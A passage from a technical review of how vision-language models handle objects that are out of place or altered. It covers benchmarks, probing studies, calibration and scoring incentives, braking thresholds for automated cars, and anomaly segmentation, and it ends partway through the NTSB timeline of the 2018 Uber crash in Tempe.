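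Much of this knowledge could come from text. Vilas and colleagues gave InternVL's underlying language model only the name of each object. It chose a plausible scene 94% of the time, more often than InternVL did when shown the object. But LLaVA's language model chose a plausible scene 79% of the time, less often than LLaVA itself (85%).

The researchers also asked the models to name the objects, all of which belonged in their scenes. Removing the background lowered InternVL's accuracy from 91% to 76%, as might be expected, but raised LLaVA's from 62% to 71%.

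The test also made the background unusually informative. Each question listed the correct object and seven others, each typical of a different type of scene. A model that recognised a kitchen could choose "stove" without finding the stove, which may partly explain why InternVL did better with the full picture. LLaVA did worse with the full picture despite this clue, possibly because the question didn't indicate which object to name.

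Vilas and colleagues then compared each model's internal representation of an object with and without its background. The less the representation changed, the more often the model named the object correctly, even after accounting for the object's size. This is a correlation, and easily recognised objects may simply have more stable representations. Still, it fits the evidence from detectors that surrounding pixels can alter how a network represents an object.

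### Newer models and unprompted reports

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all newer than GPT-5, on 124 generated scenes. Each scene contained an unusual object and lacked a typical one, which the researchers had erased.

Gemini 3 Flash found 92% of the unusual objects, Claude Opus 4.6 found 82% and GPT-5.2 found 81%. Two large open models from earlier generations, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL2.5-78B, found about 60%. But when Gemini reported an object, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 95% for Claude and 98% for GPT-5.2.

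We can't compare these figures directly with GPT-5's 71% on ORIC, because the pictures differ and many of the DO-Bench questions included a misleading statement, such as a claim that the user was certain the object was not in the image. Wang and colleagues call such statements contextual priors, but the statements come from the user, not the scene. A model could avoid being misled by them and still rely too much on an object's surroundings.

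The cropped pictures in DO-Bench are more informative about scene context. With a neutral question, most models missed fewer unusual objects when they saw only the object and its neighbours, and fewer still when they saw only the object. But cropping removes the scene and makes the object fill more of the picture, and either change could help. GPT-5.2 still missed 12.5% of the objects in these closer views, so some of its misses probably had causes other than the wider scene. DO-Bench also has no comparison with objects that are present and belong in the scene.

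*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares people with eight models on generated pictures that violate common sense in five ways, including objects in unlikely scenes, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom. The score is the share of pictures for which a person or model answers all six multiple-choice questions correctly. People scored 96%. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60%, compared with 86% on ordinary pictures.

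Requiring all six answers to be correct makes the gap look larger than scoring each question separately would. A model that got each question right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 60%. The ordinary pictures also had an easier set of questions. Models averaged over 95% on one of those six questions even when visual noise replaced the picture.

Objects in unlikely scenes were the easiest violation for most of the eight models. GPT-4.1 scored 62% on pictures that included such an object, but 45% on pictures with an object in an impossible state or use, such as a burning ice cube. All eight models are older than GPT-5, so these scores don't show how large the gap between models and people is today.

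These benchmarks all direct the model to an object or ask about the picture's contents. In ordinary use, people may not think to ask about a train in an office. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) adapted the gorilla experiment to test four VLMs, adding a clearly visible foreign object to each of 12 chest images. Every model mentioned the object less often when asked to count pairs of ribs than when asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected.

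A model could report the object in one condition and fail to mention it in the other, given the same image, so an omission did not mean the model couldn't detect the object. The model may have treated the object as irrelevant to the count, or the counting task may have kept the information out of its answer. A high score on ORIC would not rule out such omissions, because every ORIC question names the object.

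## When a model's stored knowledge overrides what the image shows

If a model is shown a dog with five legs and answers "four", its expectation comes from what it has learned about dogs, and would be the same in a kitchen or a park. This is a prior about the object, whereas the expectation that a train is unlikely in an office is a contextual prior. Both enter Bayes' rule in the same way. But a model has to recognise the dog before it can apply what it has learned about dogs, so better recognition can make this kind of error more likely.

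### Familiar things with one detail changed

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on images of familiar subjects with one altered detail. Its benchmark, VLMBias, includes dogs with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes, chessboards with a missing piece and Sudoku grids with an extra row. Most questions asked the models to count the altered feature.

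All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they were right 17.05% of the time on average, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version. They did worst on animals' legs and on the rows and columns of game boards, at about 2% each. The average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, which could be answered correctly half the time by guessing. Without those questions, the average would be about 11%.

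Asking the models to double-check their answers raised accuracy by just 2.7 points, and telling them to rely only on what was visible raised it by 1.9. GPT-5, tested later, scored 30.7% overall, largely because it got 85% of the chess questions right, and it scored 4.8% on animals.

The perfect scores on unaltered pictures show that the models had stored knowledge of the subjects, but not that they could count. A model that recognised a dog could answer correctly from the stored fact that dogs have four legs, without examining the legs in the picture.

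One part of VLMBias tests expectations set by the rest of the image instead of stored knowledge. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks followed a pattern in every cell but one. The models could not have memorised these grids, yet 43% of their answers about the odd cell matched what the pattern predicted, and only 22% were right.

Removing the background raised average accuracy across all the kinds of picture from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. Familiar answers fell by about 41 points but correct ones rose by only 21, so many of the new answers must have been wrong in some other way.

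### Are the pictures too strange, or is counting too hard?

These results could have little to do with priors. VLMs often count badly, and a generated picture of a five-legged dog may look odd in ways that would confuse any model.

The extra legs were easy enough for people to see. When 78 people counted animals' legs after a timed look at each picture, they were right about the altered animals 50% of the time after 0.2 seconds and 94% after two seconds. The models also failed on flags and game boards that the researchers drew with code, so traces of an image generator can't explain all the errors. Tripling the resolution raised the models' accuracy by less than 3 points.

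To test whether counting itself was the difficulty, the researchers tested a small version of LLaVA-OneVision on both animal legs and plain rectangles, which have no familiar number. The model distinguished four rectangles from five with 65.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On animals with four or five legs, its accuracy was 49.7%, and it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged ones. This model counted poorly even without a misleading prior, and did worse with one. The five models in the main test are much larger and may be better at counting rectangles.

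Models also make such errors when they don't have to count. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark that mostly asks what something is. Each of its 300 questions has three pictures. One fits the expected answer, such as a round soccer ball, and two contradict it, such as a ring-shaped one. People were right on 98.3% of the unexpected pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 70.0% and GPT-4o on 66.2%.

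GPT-4o scored 91.0% on the expected pictures. When it saw only the questions, it still gave 92.3% of the expected answers but almost none of the unexpected ones, so the unexpected pictures did contradict what the model would answer without seeing them. Each question began with a misleading statement of the usual fact. Without that statement, GPT-4o's score on the unexpected pictures fell to 56.0%, so the statement did not cause its errors.

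### Pairs of normal and altered pictures

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of generated pictures, each showing a normal and a counterfactual version of the same scene. A hundred pairs concern counts, such as a hand with six fingers; a hundred concern relations, such as mice hunting a cat; and a hundred concern attributes, such as a blue banana. The models saw one picture at a time and answered a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice question with four options, including the common-sense answer.

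The benchmark's main measures are:

accuracy drop = normal accuracy − counterfactual accuracy

relative drop = accuracy drop ÷ normal accuracy

collapse rate = counterfactual errors that match common sense ÷ all counterfactual errors

In the multiple-choice test, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 94.7% on normal pictures and 58.9% on counterfactual ones. Its accuracy drop was 35.8 points, or 37.8% of its normal accuracy. These are the multiple-choice results for all eight models in the main comparison:

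| Model | Normal | Counterfactual | Relative drop | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 89.0% | 81.7% | 8.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 95.6% | 74.4% | 22.2% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 94.3% | 71.7% | 24.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 66.0% | 24.4% | 74.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 91.7% | 64.7% | 29.5% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 64.7% | 31.2% | 85.9% |
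| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 58.9% | 37.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.3% | 53.3% | 43.5% | 78.6% |

The yes-or-no questions were easier. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro even did slightly better on counterfactual pictures (90.3%) than on normal ones (87.7%).

Chen and colleagues argue that when a model succeeds on the normal picture and fails on its partner, the prior is the best explanation. But a model can answer the normal question from memory, which is also the problem with the perfect scores in VLMBias. The collapse rate is better evidence, because a model that chose at random among the three wrong options would pick the common-sense one a third of the time, and all eight models picked it far more often.

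All eight models also had a lower collapse rate for counts than for attributes. The rates were 54% for counts and 88% for attributes with GPT-5.4, and 43% and 81% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. More of the counting errors were therefore ordinary miscounts. But the attribute questions have their own weakness. Some are about properties that are hard to see in a photograph, such as the density of a piece of foam, so it is reasonable for a model to answer based on what foam is usually like.

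### Larger models, reasoning models and newer models

Chen and colleagues also compared four sizes of Qwen3-VL, each in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Thinking version, which first writes out its reasoning. The table averages the yes-or-no and multiple-choice results, so random guessing would score about 37.5%:

| Parameters | Instruct: counterfactual accuracy | Thinking: counterfactual accuracy | Instruct: relative drop | Thinking: relative drop |
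|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 36.2% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| 4 billion | 43.2% | 51.2% | 52.4% | 45.4% |
| 8 billion | 43.5% | 51.5% | 53.6% | 45.5% |
| 32 billion | 50.8% | 58.4% | 45.4% | 37.9% |

The Thinking version did better than the Instruct version at every size, and the smallest Thinking model beat the largest Instruct one. But when the Thinking models made errors, they were not consistently less likely to choose the common-sense answer. At 8 billion parameters, the multiple-choice collapse rate was 89% for Thinking and 79% for Instruct. The two versions also had different training, so writing out the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

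VLMBias found less benefit from model size. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7-billion version, and the larger model was slightly less accurate. In the reasoning models, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to overthinking, but models may also reason for longer about harder pictures.

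The evidence on models from late 2026 comes from an easier task. Vankadaru and DuTell asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to complete sentences about pictures like the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. They kept only the cases where the model gave the expected answer without the picture. When shown the picture, GPT-6.1 Sol answered from it 90.1% of the time, Claude 92.0% and Gemini 95.1%. The study's eleven open models, which were scored slightly differently, ranged from 64% to 82%.

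These figures exclude the 10 to 12% of replies that matched neither answer, and counting those as failures would lower the three scores to roughly 80 to 85%. Strong blur reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's score to 76.1%. The newer models clearly don't ignore surprising images in general, but completing a sentence about an eagle doesn't show whether they can count the legs on a five-legged dog.

### Does the model lose the extra leg or override it?

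When a model answers "four" for a five-legged animal, it may have lost the information about the fifth leg during processing, or it may still have the information but not use it. Vo and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. A probe on the output of LLaVA-OneVision's image encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy. A probe on the last layer of the language model still reached 89.1%, although the full model performed at chance.

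They concluded that the language model overrides what the encoder detects, but the model could also be weighing its prior correctly. If the probe is equally reliable for both kinds of animal, 95% accuracy is a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1. The probe learned from a balanced set of pictures, but if only one dog in 10,000 had five legs, evidence of 20 to 1 would leave the odds of a fifth leg at 1 to 500. A model with an accurate prior should then answer "four". The probe therefore shows that information about the extra leg survives, but not that the model gives its prior too much weight.

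Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested separately whether the information is present and whether the model's answer follows it. Each layer of a VLM's language model updates a list of numbers for every part of the image and every word. The researchers trained another network to redraw the picture from the image's numbers in the last layer. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so it wouldn't have learned to add a fifth leg on its own.

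The VLMs then received pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 97.8% of cases for Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5-4B, and in 93.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. All three VLMs had scored close to zero when asked to count the legs in such pictures.

The redrawing is strong evidence that the model keeps the leg as part of the animal's shape. But the model may still never work out that there are five legs, just as the original photograph shows the legs without giving their number. The test also covered only coarse features, and other research has found that image encoders discard fine detail.

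For the second test, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called WhatIfVis from 3,049 counterfactual pictures. They asked each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image and answer from general knowledge. A model passed only if it favoured the right answer both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always answered from the image, or always from general knowledge, would score zero. Six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families averaged 14.7%.

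The models had the most trouble following the image. When told to use it, they did so 45.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% when a sentence stated the same fact. When told to ignore the evidence, they did about equally well with images (68.9%) and sentences (69.5%). The sentences had an advantage, because a model that reads "the horse has five legs" doesn't have to count them.

Extra training on questions about places and times raised the average to 52.7%. It also greatly improved answers about colour, so the models must already have had much of the information they needed. Answers about counts and weights improved least. The redrawn pictures had shown the extra legs, so for counts, the models may be failing to turn what is in the picture into a number.

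### Following the evidence through the layers

Researchers can trace the conflict inside a model with activation patching. They run the model on two versions of an input and store its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Then they repeat one run, replacing the activations at one place with those from the other run. If the answer shifts towards the other run's answer, the activations at that place carried the relevant information.

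Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on colour pictures and replaced some of its activations with those from a grey copy of the same picture. They patched either the positions that hold the image or the last position, where the model produces its answer. In the early layers, only patching the image positions weakened the model's preference for the answer shown in the image. In the late layers, the weakening came mainly from patching the last position. The evidence moved from the image positions to the last position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

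Evidence took the same route when the image agreed with the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell also detected no difference in where it crossed between pictures the model followed and pictures it overrode. This suggests that the evidence often reaches the answer but is outweighed there. However, they could trace only pictures for which removing the colour noticeably changed the model's preference (162 of 425 in LLaVA-NeXT), so the method can't be used to trace evidence that had little influence to begin with.

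Attention heads are the units that move information between positions. Vankadaru and DuTell picked the 20 heads in each model that most strongly favoured the image's answer. In ten of the eleven models, switching these heads off reversed 4 to 25% of the answers that had followed the image. In the nine models tested, tripling their effect corrected only 12 to 33% of the answers in which stored knowledge had overridden the image, so weak signals from these heads explain only some of the errors. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that most of the heads favouring the image are the same across two sets of counterfactual pictures, 13 of 20 in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of 20 in Gemma 3.

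The results may not transfer fully to real photographs. On real photographs, three LLaVA models were 22 to 37 points less accurate when the image contradicted the answer they gave without seeing it. But that answer mostly reflected a habit of saying "yes" or "no" rather than knowledge about an object. Changing the object also no longer affected the model's preference more than changing the rest of the picture did.

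### When the image overrides what the model knows

The image can also override a model's stored knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was, the models were right at least 86% of the time. When asked what colour a strawberry usually is, they were right only 18 to 56% of the time, compared with more than 90% when the strawberry in the picture was red.

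For cases in which a model had answered both questions correctly, Lietzow and colleagues then switched off 2.5 to 4.8% of its attention heads. This changed 68 to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture itself. For colour, these models seem to answer from the image by default and need extra processing to answer from stored knowledge.

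Li and colleagues found the same split within one set of models. Before the extra training, the models relied more on the image for colour and size, and more on stored knowledge for counts, weights, places and times. A strawberry recoloured blue is blue all over, while a fifth leg is a small part of a dog and easy to confuse with the other four. The image therefore gives much stronger evidence of the changed colour than of the extra leg, so even a model that gave its stored knowledge the right weight would follow the image more often for colours than for legs.

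## Are the errors confident, and does that matter for action?

GPT-5 answered that there was no train in the office, but it would have given the same answer whether it put the probability of a train at 49% or 0.01%, because Li and colleagues set the models to choose their most probable reply. They describe models as "confidently" rejecting out-of-place objects, but for VLMs they scored only the yes-or-no answers. Wang and colleagues point out that most tests of object hallucination also score only these answers.

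Even a very low score doesn't show that a model is confident in its errors. Vo and colleagues also asked VLMs yes-or-no questions about their altered pictures, such as whether a five-legged puma was an animal with four legs. The models were right about 25% of the time, half the rate expected from random guessing. They clearly lean towards the familiar answer, but a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% on three-quarters of the pictures would get the same score as one that gives it 99%.

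### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right (75%). It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0 points. Weighted by each group's share of the answers, the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

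A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on incongruent pictures. Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 pictures, always with 90% confidence. It is right on 880 of the 950 ordinary pictures and 20 of the 50 incongruent ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, so its calibration error is zero. But on the incongruent pictures it is only 40% accurate, with the same 90% confidence.

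Testing only incongruent pictures creates the opposite problem. The recogniser that correctly gave the office train a 9% chance is 91% confident that there is no train. If every office in the test contained a train, it would always be wrong and have a calibration error of 91 points, even though its probabilities are accurate in the real world. High confidence on such a test therefore does not by itself show that a recogniser overweights its prior.

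### How confident classifiers and VLMs are

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 across the labels it was trained on, so it cannot output "none of these". It can still spread its probability over several labels, so a 2017 method called maximum softmax treats a low top probability as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

*OoDDINO* (2025) lists results for a method that flags pixels with a low top probability, tested on real street photographs containing unexpected objects. A random pixel from an unexpected object got a lower top probability than a random ordinary pixel about 91% of the time, so classifiers do tend to be less confident about unfamiliar things. But a threshold that catches enough of these pixels to be useful would also flag many ordinary ones. The method's false-alarm rate was 10%, or more than 200,000 pixels in a 1,024 by 2,048 picture.

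For VLMs, researchers either ask the model to state its confidence or read the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Stated confidence is often too high even on ordinary pictures. On Vietnamese exam questions with images, *VMMU* (2025) reports a calibration error of 48 points for GPT-4.1 and 18 for o3, which reasons before answering. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) describes most VLMs as overconfident and o3 as well calibrated. Newer models may be better calibrated.

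VLMs can also be confident about objects that are not there, with some stating near-100% certainty (*Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, 2025). *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that a VLM's answer probabilities showed more confidence when it said "yes" than when it said "no". VLMs also said "yes" more often when the questions named more plausible objects. However, they often said "yes" even without a picture, so some of this is a general tendency to answer "yes" rather than an effect of the scene.

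In image captions, by contrast, low confidence may be a sign of error. *TruthPrInt* (2025) reports that low-confidence words often come before an invented object, although a figure caption in the paper states the comparison in reverse.

The large benchmarks of incongruent and counterfactual pictures score models' answers but not their confidence. In the closest measurement of calibration, *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) tested four open VLMs on 2,000 questions about photographs. They blurred or cropped the pictures, or added text that contradicted them. Accuracy fell from about 93% to between 41% and 60%, and the calibration error under these conditions was 16 to 30 points. But the conflict was between a picture and text, not between an object and its background, and three of the four models were compressed, which may have changed their scores.

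*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about how firmly models hold a wrong answer. The researchers tested 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had a normal picture and one altered to show an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered pictures matched the usual number. The researchers then told the models that some images were digitally altered and to count only what they saw.

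This warning raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. It should have corrected many of the errors if most had been close calls, so many probably were not. But the models may also have ignored the warning or been unable to count the parts.

Confidence is most useful if it falls when the model sees poorly. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence depended less on how well it described the image than on the quality of its reasoning or answer. *VL-Calibration* (2026) introduces a training method that reduces calibration error, but *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* found that this training did not make confidence depend more closely on the quality of the description. A model can become better calibrated by learning which kinds of question are hard, without learning to detect when it has misread a particular image.

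### Errors that survive rewording

Li and colleagues asked each ORIC question in four ways, such as "Is there a train in the image?" and "Can you see a train in the image?". They studied errors that GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-9B made with all four wordings. They describe 100 such errors per model, but the published counts add up to 50.

Objects that would complete a set, like a fork beside a knife and plate, accounted for 8 to 11 of each model's 50 errors (16 to 22%) but 11% of the questions that the researchers checked by hand. Such objects may be especially misleading, although the numbers are small.

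Some researchers use the stability of a model's answer when the question is reworded as a substitute for confidence. *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (2025) describes two versions, one that counts how often the answers agree and one that also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. If a model answers "no" four times with a probability of 55% each time, the first version gives a confidence of 100% and the second gives 55%. Li and colleagues had only the answers, not their probabilities, so the persistent errors they found could be confident mistakes or cases where the model slightly favored the wrong answer each time.

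### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes overconfident answers partly to how developers score models. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. A model with a 9% chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Always guessing therefore maximizes the expected score, however uncertain the model is.

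"Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. It argues that optimising models for such tests produces models that guess. It also cites GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This fits the argument, but reinforcement learning changes more than a model's willingness to guess.

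Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and to deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain.

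The argument applies to questions about pictures as well as text, including those in ORIC, which accepts only "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues also use it to explain why models follow the scene, suggesting that rewards for guessing push models towards contextual priors. This doesn't follow from the scoring alone, because the best guess is whichever answer is more probable given both the scene and the object. The scoring explains why a model answers "no train" instead of "I can't tell", but not why it would weigh the scene more heavily than the true frequencies justify.

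The argument also fits some kinds of training better than others. The usual training loss for image classifiers already penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a train is present in 9% of similar pictures, a classifier minimises its average loss by assigning a probability of 9%. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which tend to be calibrated when trained only to predict text. Models have an incentive to guess when developers reward only the final answer. Li and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on ORIC-style questions, giving a point for a correct "yes" or "no" and nothing for expressing doubt.

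Some errors have little to do with incentives. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" even when told to answer only if it knew. They attribute this to the model's limitations, because a reasoning model spelled out the word and counted correctly. Miscounting a dog's legs looks similar, but reasoning helps much less with pictures. In CounterCount, reasoning first raised four VLMs' accuracy on altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 points.

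Kalai and colleagues support their case with proofs and a survey of benchmarks. They did not retrain a model under different scoring to see whether it expressed doubt more often, so the size of the effect is unknown for both text and images.

### When to brake

A car that may have an obstacle ahead faces a choice much like answering or abstaining. Let p be the probability of an obstacle, C_false the cost of braking for nothing and C_miss the cost of hitting something:

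expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × C_false

expected cost of driving on = p × C_miss

Braking is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Rearranging gives the rule:

brake if p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for braking is 50%, as in a test that counts all errors equally. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. A calibrated probability of 9% is ample reason to brake, because driving on has an expected harm of 0.09 × 1,000 = 90, compared with 0.91 for braking.

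This changes which errors are dangerous. Suppose the earlier odds for the office train described an obstacle on a road instead, so the prior odds are 1 to 10,000. In powers of ten, the threshold for the most probable label is 0, but the threshold for braking is −3:

| Case | Sum | Most probable label | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prior, weak evidence | −4 + 3 = −1 | No obstacle | Brake |
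| Overweighted prior (w = 1.5), strong evidence | −6 + 5 = −1 | No obstacle | Brake |
| Overweighted prior (w = 2), weak evidence | −8 + 3 = −5 | No obstacle | Drive on |
| Unread evidence | −4 + 0 = −4 | No obstacle | Drive on |

All four cases produce the same label, but only the last two lead to a collision. A strong prior is therefore dangerous mainly when the estimated probability of an obstacle is so wrong that it falls below the braking threshold, or when the system passes on only the label "no obstacle", which hides the difference between 9% and 0.01%.

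Object detectors output a graded score, so their users can choose the threshold. In ORIC, Li and colleagues counted a detector score of 0.25 or higher as "yes" because this threshold balanced precision and recall. The designers of a driving system would need to choose a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. They would also need to know how often detections with a score of 0.25 are correct, because a detector's score is not necessarily a calibrated probability.

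Calibration error is a poor guide to whether a car would brake correctly. If a system reports a 0.05% chance of an obstacle when the true chance is 9%, it is off by only about 9 points but fails to brake. If it reports 60% when the true chance is 90%, it is off by 30 points but still brakes. Checking very low probabilities also takes a lot of data, because even 10,000 cases with a true probability of 0.1% would include only about ten obstacles.

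The rule simplifies driving by allowing only two actions, whereas a real car can also slow down and look again. A car that brakes whenever the probability is just above 0.1% will brake nearly 1,000 times for each real obstacle, mostly for false alarms. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, which raises C_false and therefore the threshold. Concern about false alarms led Uber to delay emergency braking by a second in its automated test cars.

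### Finding unfamiliar objects on the road

A car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. In anomaly segmentation, a network scores every pixel for how unfamiliar it looks. The networks usually learn what is familiar from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs labeled with 19 classes, such as road, vegetation and sky. Anything outside those classes counts as an anomaly.

Fishyscapes, an early benchmark, has two main parts. One contains Cityscapes photographs with artificially inserted objects. The other contains real street photographs with 37 types of unexpected obstacle, according to *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021). *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced a test with anomalies anywhere in the street scene and another with obstacles on the road ahead.

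Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, combine several steps to score each pixel:

1. Two pretrained DINOv3 networks describe each small area of the picture with lists of numbers.
2. Further networks, trained on Cityscapes, estimate how common such a description is within each known class. They weight these estimates by how often each class appears and add them up. A low total means that the area looks unfamiliar.
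3. SAM3, a model that divides pictures into objects and regions, groups the areas into segments. Each pixel's score then reflects the average for its segment.
4. SAM3 also finds everything that matches the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and the system gives those pixels the lowest score in the picture.

These are SAFe's results after training on Cityscapes. ISSU is a newer and larger benchmark, and the figures come from its "static" subset. The last column gives the share of ordinary pixels that the system flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones:

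| Test | Average precision | Ordinary pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles on the road | 95.5% | 0.04% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies anywhere | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| ISSU, obstacles on the road | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| ISSU, road anomalies | 32.1% | 16.9% |

On the first test, the system flags 95% of anomalous pixels and 0.04% of ordinary ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2,400. If the prior odds of an anomaly at a given pixel were 1 to 10,000, then by Bayes' rule a flag would raise the probability of an anomaly to about 19%. On the last test, the ratio is only 5.6, so a flag would raise the probability to about 0.06%, below the 0.1% braking threshold. The prior odds are invented and a real system would combine many pixels, but a flag from the same system can clearly be much stronger evidence on some kinds of road scene than on others.

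Results also depend on where the training pictures come from. On the ISSU test, RbA, a method from 2023, flagged 3.9% of ordinary pixels as anomalous after training on ISSU's own pictures, but 80.7% after training on Cityscapes. SAFe's rate barely changed, from 17.7% with ISSU training to 16.9% with Cityscapes.

Scoring by pixel can hide a missed object. Suppose a picture contains a cow that fills 20,000 pixels and a brick that fills 200. A system that finds the whole cow and misses the brick still catches 99% of the anomalous pixels. *OoDIS* (2024) therefore relabels the photographs from Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan so that each object counts separately. On this test, SAFe's average precision was 41.7% for obstacles on the road and 17.7% for anomalies anywhere. These scores also penalise imprecise outlines, which matter little for braking, and they rose to 66.7% and 26.3% when the test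 accepted rougher outlines.

SAFe's last step also relies on an assumption about context. If SAM3 mistakes a small object for part of the road, the system erases the evidence it had found there. On the real photographs from Fishyscapes, grouping pixels and then suppressing familiar regions raised average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%. But the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged when detecting 95% of anomalous ones rose from 2.5% to 11.0%. The two steps improved the overall ranking but made the hardest anomalous pixels harder to catch, and misses matter most when deciding whether to brake.

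SAFe also takes 7.7 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 107 metres in that time. The SAM3 steps account for three-quarters of the delay, so even without them the car would travel about 27 metres.

The tests cover a limited range of conditions. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle photographs were taken in Germany and Switzerland, in daylight and clear weather. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces a benchmark with more varied weather, and *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes another, Spotting the Unexpected, that uses 3D data.

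These benchmarks also measure whether a system detects unfamiliar objects, which is different from detecting familiar objects in unlikely places. A person lying on a motorway belongs to one of the 19 known classes, so the benchmarks don't count them as an anomaly. A system could give the person a low unfamiliarity score and still get a perfect result on the test.

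## Rare events in driving and medicine

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had categories for both people and bicycles, but its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained a record of how the software had labelled Herzberg and the paths it predicted for her. The timeline appears in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and in its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

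### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Shortly before 10 p.m. it was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a street with working streetlights. Herzberg was crossing from the left, about 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

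| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
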